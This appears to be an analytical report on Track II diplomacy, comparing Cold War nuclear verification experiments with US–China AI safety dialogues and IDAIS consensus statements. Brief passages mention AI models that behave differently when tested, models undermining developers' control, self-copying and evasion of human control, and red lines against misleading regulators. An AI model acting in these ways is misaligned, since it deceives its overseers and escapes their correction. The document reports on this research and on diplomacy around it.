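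In the early 1980s, with relations poor again after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the conference set up smaller task forces. Harold Saunders, a former American assistant secretary of state, co-chaired the one on regional conflicts, at first with the Soviet side's Yevgeny Primakov, later Russia's prime minister. The group met about twice a year. Saunders came to believe that regular meetings of much the same people had let the group analyse problems together, whereas a one-off conference would have produced speeches.

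He later turned this experience into a method called sustained dialogue, which he set out in his book *A Public Peace Process* (1999). It has five stages:

1. People on each side decide to take part, which may itself take a long time.
2. They describe the problems between them and the relationships behind those problems, usually with a good deal of blame.
3. They choose a few problems, examine them closely and settle on a direction.
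4. They work out a series of steps that each side could take, and what would get in the way.
5. They find ways to put those steps into practice.

A group may have to return to an earlier stage when events upset it. Herbert Kelman's workshops went through a similar sequence, from fears and needs to possible solutions and the obstacles to them, in a long weekend. Saunders allowed much more time. If the second, third and fourth stages each took two meetings, a group that met twice a year would need three years for them.

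Saunders and his Russian colleagues used the method again in Tajikistan, where they began a dialogue in 1993, during the civil war. It met more than 30 times, and some participants also took part in the official peace talks. This shows that people other than prominent Soviets and Americans can sustain such a process, but not that the later meetings changed beliefs that the first few had not. Saunders was also judging a method that he had largely created.

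The Soviet side of the Dartmouth Conference is also hard to interpret. A Soviet participant who spoke more openly in 1988 than in 1982 may have learned from six years of discussion with Americans. He may also have been responding to Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985 and made it much safer to be open. In a longer dialogue, both the discussions and outside events have more time to change participants.

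### Brookings and Tsinghua since 2019

The dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) is among the best-documented long series on AI. It began after a session on AI at a Tsinghua forum in July 2019, when Brookings approached Fu Ying, who then chaired the centre. The two teams first met that October. Two foundations, the Berggruen Institute and Minderoo, have paid for the meetings. There had been 14 rounds by June 2026, according to Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*

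That works out at about one round every six months, as often as Saunders's task force met, but the actual schedule was uneven. The pandemic forced the group online. Chris Meserole, who helped to found the dialogue, said in Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025) that it helped to have met in person first. The group held its ninth round in Munich in February 2024, its tenth in Bali in June and its eleventh in Venice in October. CISS (2024) counted more than 30 participants in Bali and reported that the Venice meeting lasted one day. After the twelfth round in February 2025, nine months passed before the thirteenth. The United States and China were in a trade war for much of that time, and the group met again about two weeks after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Busan. The timing may be a coincidence, but Xiao Qian of CISS has said that new sanctions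 make the dialogue harder.

Official talks have often been less durable than unofficial ones. Kimmel recalls that China suspended its military, law-enforcement and climate dialogues with the United States after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022. The Brookings–Tsinghua group continued through that crisis and two changes of American president.

Fourteen rounds take less time than one might expect. The six rounds from February 2024 to February 2026 took about ten days, or 80 hours at eight hours a day. The median sceptic in the 2023 debate spent the same amount of time in eight weeks. The dialogue's total excludes dinners, preparation and the working group that compiled a glossary of AI terms.

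Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official who leads the American team, described the membership as "consistent", which is probably true of a core group. Meserole kept attending after leaving Brookings, but Dong Ting of CISS became directly involved only in 2023, and Kahl had led his team for just a couple of years. On the Chinese side, Xiao drew on a pool of more than 20 experts, not all of whom could attend every round.

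### What changed over 14 rounds

One of the clearest claims that participants changed their minds is about the earliest meetings. Before the first rounds, each team wrote memos that included its understanding of how AI systems fail. Meserole considered these memos among the most useful things the group did. Some people in both countries had argued that caution was pointless because the other side did not understand the dangers and would rush ahead regardless. The memos gave participants a reason to reject that argument. If Meserole is right, an important belief about the other side changed near the start, as one would expect if meetings have diminishing returns.

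Disagreement about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals or surpasses human thinking in all areas, lasted much longer. Five years of meetings made the participants good at explaining this disagreement but did not end it. After 11 rounds, Ryan Hass of Brookings still had the impression that the Chinese participants were more doubtful that AGI would arrive soon, or at all. Lu Chuanying, one of those participants, said he did not think current methods would lead to it. Dong attributed the difference partly to philosophical traditions and partly to investors, who put Chinese start-ups under more pressure to make money quickly. Xiao pointed out that Chinese experts also disagree fiercely among themselves.

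The agenda moved further than that. In 2024 the group was comparing definitions of terms such as "autonomous weapons systems" (Brookings, *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*). At the twelfth round, the two teams proposed 20 terms for AI risks and exchanged definitions of nine of them (CISS, *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)*, 2025). In Dubai that November, they discussed how to rank risks by severity and acted out scenarios about non-state actors and AI systems that behave inconsistently (CISS, 2025). In February 2026, more than 40 people met in Munich to discuss how to keep AI systems from escaping control (CISS, 2026).

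Participants may have become more worried about losing control of AI over those two years. They may also have wanted to keep up with a subject that everyone else in the field was discussing by then.

Repeated meetings let the group try more demanding exercises. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, who designed many of its scenarios, began with simple hypothetical cases and later had Americans and Chinese play on the same team. The two sides took turns writing the scenarios, which showed each what the other feared most. But the first set of scenarios already included AI and the use of nuclear weapons, so the group did not need years of trust before discussing the most sensitive subject.

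### Uneven progress, as the participants tell it

In a Brookings podcast in July 2026, Hass described seven years of progress as "very jagged". Some rounds seemed to achieve nothing, and then the dialogue would suddenly become more productive. R. David Edelman, another participant, said in the same podcast that the dialogue took place in a context of mutual interest, not mutual trust. Eighteen months earlier, Xiao had said that the experts had built understanding and trust. The two accounts are compatible because Edelman was talking about the governments and Xiao about the experts.

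All three benefit if the dialogue has a good reputation. Hass directs the Brookings centre that works on China, Edelman is a fellow there, and Xiao is deputy director of CISS. Their institutions need donors to keep paying and governments to keep tolerating the meetings. During the podcast, Hass asked Edelman what he would say to people cynical about Track II. An American who claimed to trust Beijing would also risk being attacked in Washington, so "interest" is the safer word there, whatever the participants feel about one another.

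Hass's admission that some meetings made no progress is more credible because it is slightly embarrassing. But "jagged" progress is also hard to disprove, since a supporter can treat any fruitless meeting as the prelude to a breakthrough. Hass was also describing how productive the dialogue was, and a round may count as productive because the teams finished a document, whether or not anyone's views changed. None of the three named a participant who had changed their mind about a risk.

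### Whether only good dialogues last

Long dialogues may look successful because the unsuccessful ones ended early. Suppose organisers start 100 dialogues, of which 30 go well and 70 go badly, and none improves over time. Each year 90% of the good ones continue, but only half of the bad ones do. After five years, about 18 good dialogues and two bad ones are left. Someone who studied only the survivors would find that 90% of long dialogues go well, compared with 30% of new ones, and might wrongly conclude that dialogues improve with time.

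The same thing can happen inside a single series. If ten of 20 participants share a view at the start, and five of those who reject it stop coming, agreement rises from 50% to 67% without anyone changing their mind. Researchers therefore have to follow the same individuals, including those who leave.

A dialogue can also last for reasons that have little to do with beliefs. Donors may renew their grants out of habit, and governments may value a channel they can use in a crisis. If mutual interest sustains the Brookings–Tsinghua series, as Edelman believes, the series could continue for another seven years without any participant changing their estimate of the risk.

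Interruptions unrelated to how well a dialogue is going would help separate these explanations. In spring 2020, for example, the pandemic cancelled meetings whether or not the dialogues were going well. If anyone had been surveying participants then, researchers could have compared those whose group had just met with those whose group had been due to meet a month later.

Organisers who have more experts than seats could create a similar comparison on purpose. CISS, for example, could draw lots within its pool to decide who attends every round and who attends every second one. It could then privately ask all of them the same few questions each year. If those who attended every round changed their views no more than the others, the organisers could hold fewer meetings, or give the spare seats to people who had never attended.

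## Working together on a technical task

Participants in a dialogue could measure something together instead of spending another two days in discussion. American and Soviet scientists did this in three projects between 1986 and 1989. They set up seismometers near a Soviet nuclear test site, measured the force of each other's explosions, and looked for a nuclear warhead on a Soviet cruiser.

A shared result can persuade people who would dismiss the same claim in conversation. Suppose an American official thinks there is a 20% chance that a monitoring method works, and a Soviet scientist says that it does. If the scientist would say so 95% of the time when it works and 80% of the time when it doesn't, the official's estimate should rise only to 23%. Now suppose instead that scientists from both countries run a test that would succeed 90% of the time if the method worked and 10% of the time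 if it didn't. A success should raise the official's estimate from 20% to 69%. The official doesn't have to trust the Soviet scientist, as long as Americans helped choose the instruments and saw the readings.

Joint work also lets people see how their counterparts do their jobs. An engineer who assumes the other country's laboratories are careless can watch a colleague from one of them calibrate a detector. That could change the engineer's view of the other side even if the measurement produces the result everyone expected.

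### Seismometers in Kazakhstan

In July 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration declined, partly on the grounds that nobody could verify a halt. Underground explosions shake the ground as earthquakes do, so the technical dispute was whether seismometers could detect small tests.

Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental organisation, wanted to put monitoring stations near nuclear test sites to find out whether a test ban could be verified. In Columbia University's *Interview with Thomas B. Cochran* (2026), he recalls realising that nobody would fund stations in Nevada alone, because the project would seem to favour the Soviet Union. A colleague suggested putting stations in both countries. Frank von Hippel and Evgeny Velikhov then arranged a workshop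 in Moscow, and on 28 May 1986 the NRDC and the Soviet Academy of Sciences agreed to set up three stations around each country's main test site. According to NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986), the purpose was to demonstrate that verification was no obstacle to a test ban.

When the Americans arrived in July, they learned they did not have permission to visit the site. To get round this, Cochran and Velikhov signed a memorandum agreeing that the project did not need to record nuclear tests. The team set up its first instruments about 180 kilometres from the test site. In September 1987, American and Soviet scientists set off three large chemical explosions to measure how sensitive the stations were and how well high-frequency waves travelled through the region.

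Experts already had reason to think seismologists could detect small explosions. In 1979, as von Hippel recounts in Physics Today, an array in Norway had picked up a 500-ton chemical explosion at the same Soviet site, 4,000 kilometres away, during an earthquake. Experts learned more from the new stations about the Soviet government than about detection. Critics of test-ban treaties had long argued that Moscow would never allow enough monitoring on its territory, and now it was letting foreigners monitor there.

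This seems to have influenced Congress. One congressman showed the first seismograph in the House, which later called for a one-year halt to testing if the Soviet Union accepted inspections. There is less sign that the project changed minds in the Soviet leadership. Many Politburo members disliked it when Velikhov briefed them. Gorbachev asked him whether it should go ahead, and Velikhov later said he had replied, "Sorry boss, they are already here!"

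The Reagan administration did not change its position either. In 1987 the White House rejected a proposal from members of Congress for 12 government stations in the Soviet Union. The next year the administration told a House committee that such stations would serve no practical purpose, while complaining that there was too little data to support seismologists' claims. In *The Politics of Verification*, van der Vink and Paine (1993) conclude that officials were using doubts about verification to avoid a test ban they did not want. Paine worked for the NRDC, so this is not a neutral judgement. But Frank Gaffney, who had recently left a senior Pentagon post, wrote in 1988 that some officials welcomed time spent on irrelevant monitoring techniques because it made a complete ban easier to resist. Such officials have no reason to change their minds when a test of verification succeeds.

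### Measuring each other's explosions

Another dispute concerned tests that both governments allowed. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground explosions to 150 kilotons, about ten times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. Throughout the 1980s the United States accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. Seismologists estimated the force of an explosion, its yield, from the size of the waves it produced:

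magnitude = A + B × log(yield) + site correction

The Americans had worked out A and B mainly from their own tests in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground weakens the seismic waves. The rock under the Soviet site carries waves better, so a bomb of the same size looks bigger there. Conditions in Alaska are also unlike Nevada's, and the uncorrected formula gave 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton explosion that the United States set off there in 1965.

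The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* argues that the Carter administration introduced the site correction in 1977 for political reasons, to make Soviet violations disappear. Evernden and Marsh's *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* (1987) argues that failing to allow properly for geology had led to false accusations of cheating. The Alaskan explosion strongly supports the need for a correction, though it can't show how large the correction should be in Kazakhstan. The American government's reviewers chose one about half as large as the seismic data suggested, to make sure they didn't underestimate Soviet tests.

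Seismic estimates also had a large random error. Officials described them as accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95% of measurements of a 150-kiloton explosion would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Seismologists could reduce the error by combining estimates from different kinds of wave. Combining two independent methods, each accurate to within a factor of two, reduces the factor to about 1.6 (2 raised to the power 1/√2), and combining three reduces it to about 1.5.

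The Reagan administration preferred a method called CORRTEX, in which engineers lower an electrical cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and the speed at which it shortens indicates the yield. But a one-metre error in the distance between the bomb and the cable can change the estimate by about 50 kilotons.

The two governments agreed to try both methods on one explosion in each country, in the Joint Verification Experiment. Soviet scientists came to Nevada for the American explosion on 17 August 1988, and Americans went to the Soviet site for the other on 14 September. According to press reports cited by van der Vink and Paine, the cables in Nevada gave readings of 155 to 163 kilotons, so the Americans appeared to have broken the limit. But the Soviet news agency TASS reported that distant Soviet seismic stations had measured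 140 kilotons, as planned.

If the yield was 140 kilotons, the cables overestimated it by 11% to 16%, well within the 30% error the Americans claimed for them. The experiment therefore did not discredit the cables, but it gave American officials a good reason to accept that a reading slightly above the 150-kiloton limit did not prove cheating, because they insisted that their own explosion had been below the limit. Outside scientists could not check much of this because the US government refused to publish the data from the Soviet explosion.

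The US government softened its accusation after the experiment. In June 1988 the head of the US arms control agency told Congress that violations were likely. In February 1990 the new Bush administration reported only that "past evidence suggested" some Soviet tests had exceeded the limit. The experiment may have contributed to this change, but so may the new president and better relations. The two governments agreed on verification rules that used both methods, and the treaty entered into force in December 1990.

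Participants' recollections are mostly about one another. Siegfried Hecker, then director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, remembered that before the experiment "we were sure as hell the Russians cheated". In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Siegfried Hecker's Interview*, he says he was impressed by how much the two groups had in common, but he does not say that the measurements changed his belief about cheating. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* quotes Evgeny Avrorin, a Soviet weapons scientist, who remembered an American at the Soviet site saying, "I imagined Soviet people in an absolutely different way." The remark is a clear statement of a changed belief about the Soviets, but it comes second-hand from a Soviet scientist.

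Working together didn't always raise people's opinion of their counterparts' science. Avrorin's laboratory later wrote that the experiment had shown Soviet methods were often more accurate than American ones, according to PONARS Eurasia's *U.S.-Russia Nuclear Lab-to-Lab Cooperation*. The scientists still wanted to continue. The directors of the weapons laboratories exchanged visits in 1992, and from 1993 American and Russian scientists ran joint experiments on strong magnetic fields for 15 years. Politics still disrupted the wider cooperation, and by the end of 2014 most of the agreements behind it had lapsed or ended.

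It is unclear how much credit unofficial scientists deserve for the experiment, which was an official project. Gronlund (2023), in *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too*, credits Cochran, von Hippel, Velikhov and the Soviet physicist Roald Sagdeev with proposing it and breaking the deadlock. Hecker recalled that several people claimed the idea. Van der Vink and Paine speculate that it appealed to Soviet weapons scientists because they, like some American officials, saw the cable method as a way to put off a complete ban. If so, working on a shared task can help people postpone a decision as well as reach one.

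### A warhead on a Soviet cruiser

In the negotiations on long-range nuclear weapons, the Soviet Union wanted to limit nuclear cruise missiles on ships, but the United States objected that inspectors could not tell them from conventional ones. Someone at the Soviet Academy had told Velikhov about an instrument that could detect a warhead from a mile away. A joint group of American and Soviet scientists calculated that this was impossible, and Cochran suggested an experiment.

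On 5 July 1989 the Soviet navy anchored the cruiser *Slava* off Yalta with a single nuclear missile on board. An American team held a gamma-ray detector against the launch tube and found signs of uranium-235 and plutonium-239. The instrument could probably have identified them from about four metres. A Soviet helicopter carrying a neutron detector picked up warheads from as far as 70 metres. The original claim of a mile was therefore wrong by a factor of 23. Even the helicopter could not necessarily count the warheads, and the *Slava* was an easy test because its launcher stood unshielded above the deck.

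Cochran wrote later in 1989 that the experiment had produced "important and unexpected results". He now says he knew beforehand that such detectors could not verify a limit, and mainly wanted a chance to do the experiments. The US government had opposed the test. The 1991 treaty did not include a verified limit on these missiles, though each country made a political commitment to deploy no more than 880.

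One small change of mind is on record. A Soviet scientist told von Hippel that the helicopter had flown past American warships and detected their warheads. Von Hippel doubted that the US Navy would let it get that close, until he saw pictures of American sailors waving at it. By then, the Soviet side had shown a rival what a naval detection system could do. Twenty years later, *The Black Sea Experiment* (Belyaev, Lebedev and colleagues, 2009), written by members of the team, described the system in more detail.

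### What American and Chinese AI experts have produced

The best-known AI projects with participants from both countries have mostly involved drafting.

| Project | What participants did | From China | From the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brookings–Tsinghua glossary | Exchanged definitions of AI terms | Tsinghua's security centre and other experts | Brookings and other experts |
| Military-AI dialogue | Drafted definitions, a code of conduct and testing guidelines, and acted out accidents | Experts whom the press did not name | Jack Shanahan and other former officials |
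| Singapore Consensus, 2026 edition | Agreed on research priorities | Tsinghua, Shanghai AI Lab, Alibaba, Huawei and others | Berkeley, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others |
| International AI Safety Report | Reviewed published evidence | Zhang Ya-Qin and Andrew Yao, among others | Stuart Russell, among others |

Writing a glossary together is a modest shared task. It can prevent misunderstandings, but two teams can agree on a definition of "loss of control" and still disagree about whether it has ever happened. Organisers could test whether a glossary worked by giving both teams the same 20 descriptions of AI incidents before and after they write the definition, and asking each team privately which ones count as loss of control. If the teams agreed on 12 before and 18 afterwards, that would be evidence that the definition had helped them understand each other.

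The military-AI dialogue started the same way. When Shanahan joined in about 2020, the group was writing shared definitions and a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons. He told DefenseScoop that translation alone was not enough, because the Chinese might say "platform" where Americans said "system". The group later worked on standards for testing military AI and investigating accidents. Neither country would let the other's government lead an investigation into its own forces, so the experts had to work out how each country could trust the other to find the cause of a failure and keep the weapon out of use until it was fixed.

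The argument over a "75% safety level" shows why measurement might have helped. The figure means little until people agree on what it measures. If a weapon has a 25% chance of an accident each time a soldier uses it, the chance of at least one accident in ten uses is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or 94%. With a 1% chance per use, it is about 10%. The Chinese speaker and the shocked Americans may have had different events in mind, or they may have valued the lives at risk differently. If both teams had run the same image-recognition program on the same thousand pictures, they could at least have discussed a measured error rate.

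The Singapore Consensus is a list of research priorities for AI safety. More than 100 experts from 11 countries contributed to the 2025 edition, according to *Strengthening global AI Safety*, an article by representatives of Singapore's media regulator. The experts divided the research into three areas: assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release. Contributors met again in May 2026 and produced a new edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026). They added a fourth area, on helping society withstand failures and misuse, and a companion text on managing AI agents.

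That addition could mean that contributors changed their minds, but they attributed it to the growing number of incidents, which they said had shown that prevention was not enough. They could have drawn the same conclusion without meeting. Agreeing that a problem deserves research is also fairly easy, since nobody has to give anything up. The contributors took part as individuals, so a Huawei or OpenAI employee's participation does not commit the company.

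Contributors to the International AI Safety Report work more closely with evidence. Governments commissioned the report at the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, and Yoshua Bengio chairs it. Its writers summarise published research and say where experts disagree, and an international panel comments on drafts. Writers may read studies they would otherwise have ignored when they need a paragraph that both worried and sceptical colleagues will accept. But the reviewers work from other people's results, and nobody has published a comparison of their beliefs before and after the review.

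Some practical testing has involved several countries. Singapore organised a challenge in which experts tried to make advanced models fail in ways that mattered to the region's languages and values. China took part, along with India, Japan, South Korea and several countries in Southeast Asia, but *Strengthening global AI Safety* does not list the United States among the participants. Shanghai AI Lab and Anthropic have both tested models for extreme risks, but separately. There may be unpublicised joint American–Chinese tests.

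### What a joint AI test could look like

American and Chinese researchers could run an experiment modelled on the Joint Verification Experiment, using one AI model that anyone can download. Each team would bring its own test of whether the model can copy itself to another computer, and both teams would run both tests. Before starting, everyone would write down the result they expected and what a different result would mean.

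Such a test would be harder to interpret than an explosion, because some AI models behave differently when they detect signs of a test. Casper and Mindermann describe this as a major practical problem for safety testing. If an attempt fails, a sceptic can also say that the model lacks the ability, while a worried colleague can say that the testers didn't try hard enough. Having each team try to improve on the other's attempt would reduce this ambiguity. The Americans and the Chinese would then have to explain a surprising result together, which exchanging definitions or listing priorities doesn't require.

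### The risk of giving too much away

The main obstacle to joint technical work is that participants may leak useful knowledge. Guest and Williams (2024), in *Topics for track IIs*, distinguish two kinds of leak. A participant may pass on knowledge that helps a rival build more dangerous systems, which they call proliferation, or may reveal how capable a country's systems are when its government wanted to keep that secret.

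Safety research can cause proliferation because many techniques that make a model safer also make it more useful. Developers train models on human feedback partly to prevent harmful answers, but the same training makes models better at following instructions. Mentioning a precaution can also reveal a capability. If an American says that her company has begun testing whether its model can help make a pathogen, a Chinese listener may infer that the company thinks it can.

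Guest and Williams list topics that they consider safer:

- how developers and governments manage risks, including lessons from regulation;
- red lines that no developer should cross;
- ways to keep dangerous systems from spreading to other countries;
- published research on how accidents or misuse might happen;
- technical work that adds little to a model's power, such as detecting abnormal behaviour or making systems less inclined to seek influence;
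- tests of whether a model could evade human control.

They are more cautious about tests for offensive abilities, such as helping to build biological weapons. To run such a test well, researchers often have to draw out the ability as fully as they can, and a rival could use the same method to obtain it. Tests for loss of control carry less risk, because a government has less to gain from a model that no one, including itself, can control. They still carry some, because methods for testing whether a model can act independently may help developers build more capable agents.

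For *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), Ben Bucknall and colleagues compared areas of research by whether cooperation might advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a rival an opportunity to do harm. They concluded that shared protocols and research on verification, meaning ways to check claims about AI systems, may be suitable for cooperation. Verification is attractive, as it was in the 1980s, because each country benefits if the other trusts the instruments used for it. Each therefore has a reason to explain how those instruments work.

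Published research is the safest topic, but it may also be the least likely to change minds, because specialists have probably read it already. Guest and Williams acknowledge that discussions might be more productive if participants could describe what they had seen in unreleased models. Working with publicly available models partly solves this problem, since both teams can produce a new result without revealing their own systems. Casper and Mindermann put these models 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, so the result would not be badly out of date.

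Nuclear scientists used detailed rules to avoid revealing secrets while they worked together. The agreement for the Joint Verification Experiment was nearly three inches thick, though much of it concerned the visitors' safety. Hecker recalled that a clever team could have used the cables to learn the timing of events inside the bomb, and from that its design, so each side had to allow the agreed measurements without giving away anything else. Several participants in the later exchanges, who had worked with state secrets for their whole careers, said they had always known what they could and could not share. A university researcher or a start-up's engineer may have no such training, and it is harder to know what to withhold when a single sentence about how to train a model can be a useful secret.

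Governments may accept some leakage because they also learn from the other side. Hecker thought that his conversations with the Soviet scientists in Nevada "must have been worth millions" as intelligence. His superiors in Washington were still too cautious in 1990 to approve a visit to the Soviet laboratories.

### How the US–China laboratory exchanges ended

American and Chinese nuclear weapons laboratories had their own exchange programme in the mid-1990s. It grew out of earlier contacts, including visits to Chinese nuclear facilities that the physicist Yang Fujia arranged. Scientists from Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia worked with Chinese counterparts on subjects such as verifying a test ban and protecting nuclear material from theft. In July 1998 they jointly demonstrated equipment for guarding and tracking nuclear material at an institute in Beijing.

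The programme collapsed within a year. In May 1999 a House of Representatives committee under Christopher Cox published a report accusing China of stealing American warhead designs. Prosecutors charged Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos scientist, with 59 counts of mishandling secret information, but in 2000 they dropped 58 of them and he pleaded guilty to the other. A Stanford University critique, whose contributors included Alastair Iain Johnston and Wolfgang Panofsky, found some of the Cox report's allegations poorly supported, but by then the exchanges had stopped.

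When the accusations appeared, the fact that Chinese scientists had been in contact with American weapons laboratories was enough to cast suspicion on the joint work, even without proof that it had leaked a design. AI researchers would face the same danger if a Chinese company released a surprisingly strong model a month after a joint test. Participants could better answer the charge if they had used only public models and kept a record, agreed by both sides, of all the code and data they exchanged.

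## What produces a joint statement

Writing a joint statement usually takes less preparation than running a joint experiment. In March 2024, scientists from China and the West discussed AI for a day in Beijing, agreed on five limits for AI systems, and presented them to Chinese officials the next day. A joint statement can be written this quickly because people can sign it without agreeing on much else.

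### How a text gets written

Thirty people are too many to write a statement together, so the organisers, or a small group with members from each side, usually write a first draft. The people who write it have a good deal of influence, because the other participants mostly react to what they wrote.

The timing of the draft also matters. A Chinese dean who receives it three weeks before the meeting has time to show it to colleagues or a ministry and get permission to sign. If it arrives on the last afternoon, the dean must either sign without permission or spoil the statement by refusing. An early draft makes signing safer, but it may also make the text more cautious and turn the meeting into a negotiation over wording.

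The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) have not announced who drafts their statements. According to IDAIS, the scientists at the 2024 Venice meeting based a statement on the first day's discussions and presented it to policymakers on the second day. The text is more than 1,000 words and covers subjects from incident reporting to checks built into computer chips. That would be hard to write overnight, so the organisers probably brought a draft.

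Drafting can also continue after the meeting ends. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) came out of a meeting in Beijing that October but mentions a deal over the video app TikTok that the two governments reached later.

When a participant objects to a sentence, the drafters can delete it, weaken it or attribute it to the side that believes it. The digital-economy group, for example, attributed to the Chinese participants the view that China's limits on rare-earth exports were a response to American restrictions on chips, so the Americans did not have to agree with it.

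Organisers can also publish without claiming that everyone agrees. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) lists seven areas for possible red lines (things AI must never do), but describes its specific proposals as ideas that "gathered notable support" rather than a full consensus. A disclaimer in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes its chair ultimately responsible for the contents, so a contributor who dislikes a paragraph has less reason to block it.

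The last choice is whether people sign by name. IDAIS lists its signers individually, usually with their employers. The digital-economy group lists the members of both delegations but describes what "both sides" agreed, so a delegate who disliked one recommendation would still be listed.

### Signing without changing one's mind

Suppose five experts want to agree on how strict the rules for advanced AI should be, on a scale from 0 to 10. The ranges they would accept are 2–6, 3–8, 4–9, 1–5 and 4–10. The highest minimum is 4 and the lowest maximum is 5, so all five can sign any text from 4 to 5 without changing their minds. The expert who accepts 1–5 may privately prefer 2, and the one who accepts 4–10 may prefer 9, both before and after signing.

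If a sixth expert accepts only 6–9, there is no text that all six will sign. The organisers could persuade this expert to accept 5, in which case the expert may have changed their mind. They could also publish without the sixth name, or call for "appropriately strict" rules, which each expert can read as their own preferred number. Someone who sees only the finished statement usually can't tell which of these happened.

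Adding a signer may narrow the range of statements that everyone accepts, but can never widen it. Larger groups should therefore tend to produce vaguer texts, unless the organisers choose people who already agree.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The first IDAIS meeting took place at Ditchley Park in October 2023. The organisers released its statement on 31 October, just before governments met at Bletchley Park for the first AI Safety Summit. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) lists 19 signers. They wanted developers to register powerful models with governments, submit to independent audits, share their risk assessments and spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety. They also wanted governments to be able to shut down any system that crossed a red line, but they did not say what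 the red lines were.

The conveners emphasized different parts of this programme. Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University said that governments and companies had to invest heavily in safety research. Stuart Russell of Berkeley said that developers who could not show their systems were safe "cannot build or deploy their systems. Full stop." A person could accept Zhang's point and reject Russell's.

The second meeting, in Beijing on 10–11 March 2024, supplied the missing red lines. According to IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), no AI system should:

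- copy or improve itself without human approval and help;
- unduly increase its own power;
- substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction;
- be able to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own;
- be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about any of these dangers.

The list is much more specific than the Oxford text, but "unduly" and "substantially" leave room for disagreement. Someone who thinks an AI agent crosses the line by buying extra computing time can sign the same statement as someone who has a coup in mind. The signers repeated the demand for a third of research spending and proposed that countries allow AI products into their markets only from places whose rules had passed an international audit.

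*Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* recounts that on the second day the participants met Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee of the AI company 01.AI. The organisers reported that the officials were enthusiastic, but this is weak evidence that they were persuaded, because officials tend to be polite to famous guests.

Six months later, a larger group met for three days in Venice. They proposed an international body to bring together national AI safety authorities, and early-warning thresholds to show when a model was nearing a red line. A developer whose model crossed a threshold would have to present a "safety case", an argument, backed by evidence, that the model is safe. Futurism described the signers as clear about what governments should do but fairly vague about how the dangers would come about.

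The Venice text was less of a breakthrough than some of its supporters believed. In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Gardels called it the first consensus between leading Eastern and Western scientists on regulating AI as a global public good, but the Oxford signers had already described AI safety as a global public good eleven months earlier. Gardels co-founded the Berggruen Institute, which helped host the Venice meeting.

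The Shanghai dialogue of 22 to 25 July 2025 focused on deception by AI systems. The signers cited experiments in which AI systems had undermined their developers' attempts to control them. They called for mandatory safety tests, red lines that an international body could verify, and research on systems that are safe by design. There were 32 signers, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, and 11 of them had not signed before. The announcement names Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, as a prominent participant. His laboratory was a host, and two of its researchers signed, but he is not listed as a signer. He may have disagreed with the text or thought that the head of a major Chinese laboratory should not sign it.

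The most recent meeting took place at the Royal Society in London on 17–19 April 2026. According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), the participants drafted and signed the text during those three days. They predicted that within a year, people with very few resources would be able to mount some cyberattacks that only states could before. They recommended legally binding thresholds for testing models before release, checks on who can use the most dangerous models, and mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA. They gave particular responsibility to the United States and China.

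### Whether the texts became more precise

The statements became more precise about dangers and tests but less precise about money. In 2023 the signers mentioned red lines without listing any. In 2024 they listed five, and in 2026 they made a prediction that anyone can check in April 2027. In the Oxford and Beijing statements, the signers demanded that developers spend a third of their research budgets on safety. In the version of the Venice text in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), they asked instead for independent research funds equal to a "significant fraction" of global spending on AI research. In London they gave no figure at all.

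Gardels printed a different version of the Venice text soon after the meeting, in which the funding target is still "a third". If Gardels had an earlier draft, somebody must have objected to the number. The group was also larger than before, which fits the example of the six experts. But the drafters did not weaken everything. In Gardels' version, a safety case has to show a low probability of harm, while in the other version it has to be a "quantitative analysis" that would convince the scientific community.

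The biggest change of position was on cyberattacks, where the signers moved from forbidding an ability to managing it. The Beijing signers said that no AI system should be able to carry out damaging attacks on its own. Two years later, the London signers wrote that some systems could already perform attacks that used to take specialists weeks, and asked developers to control who could use them. Discussion may have helped, but the Mythos briefings began the same month, and anyone who followed the news had reason to conclude that it was too late for a ban.

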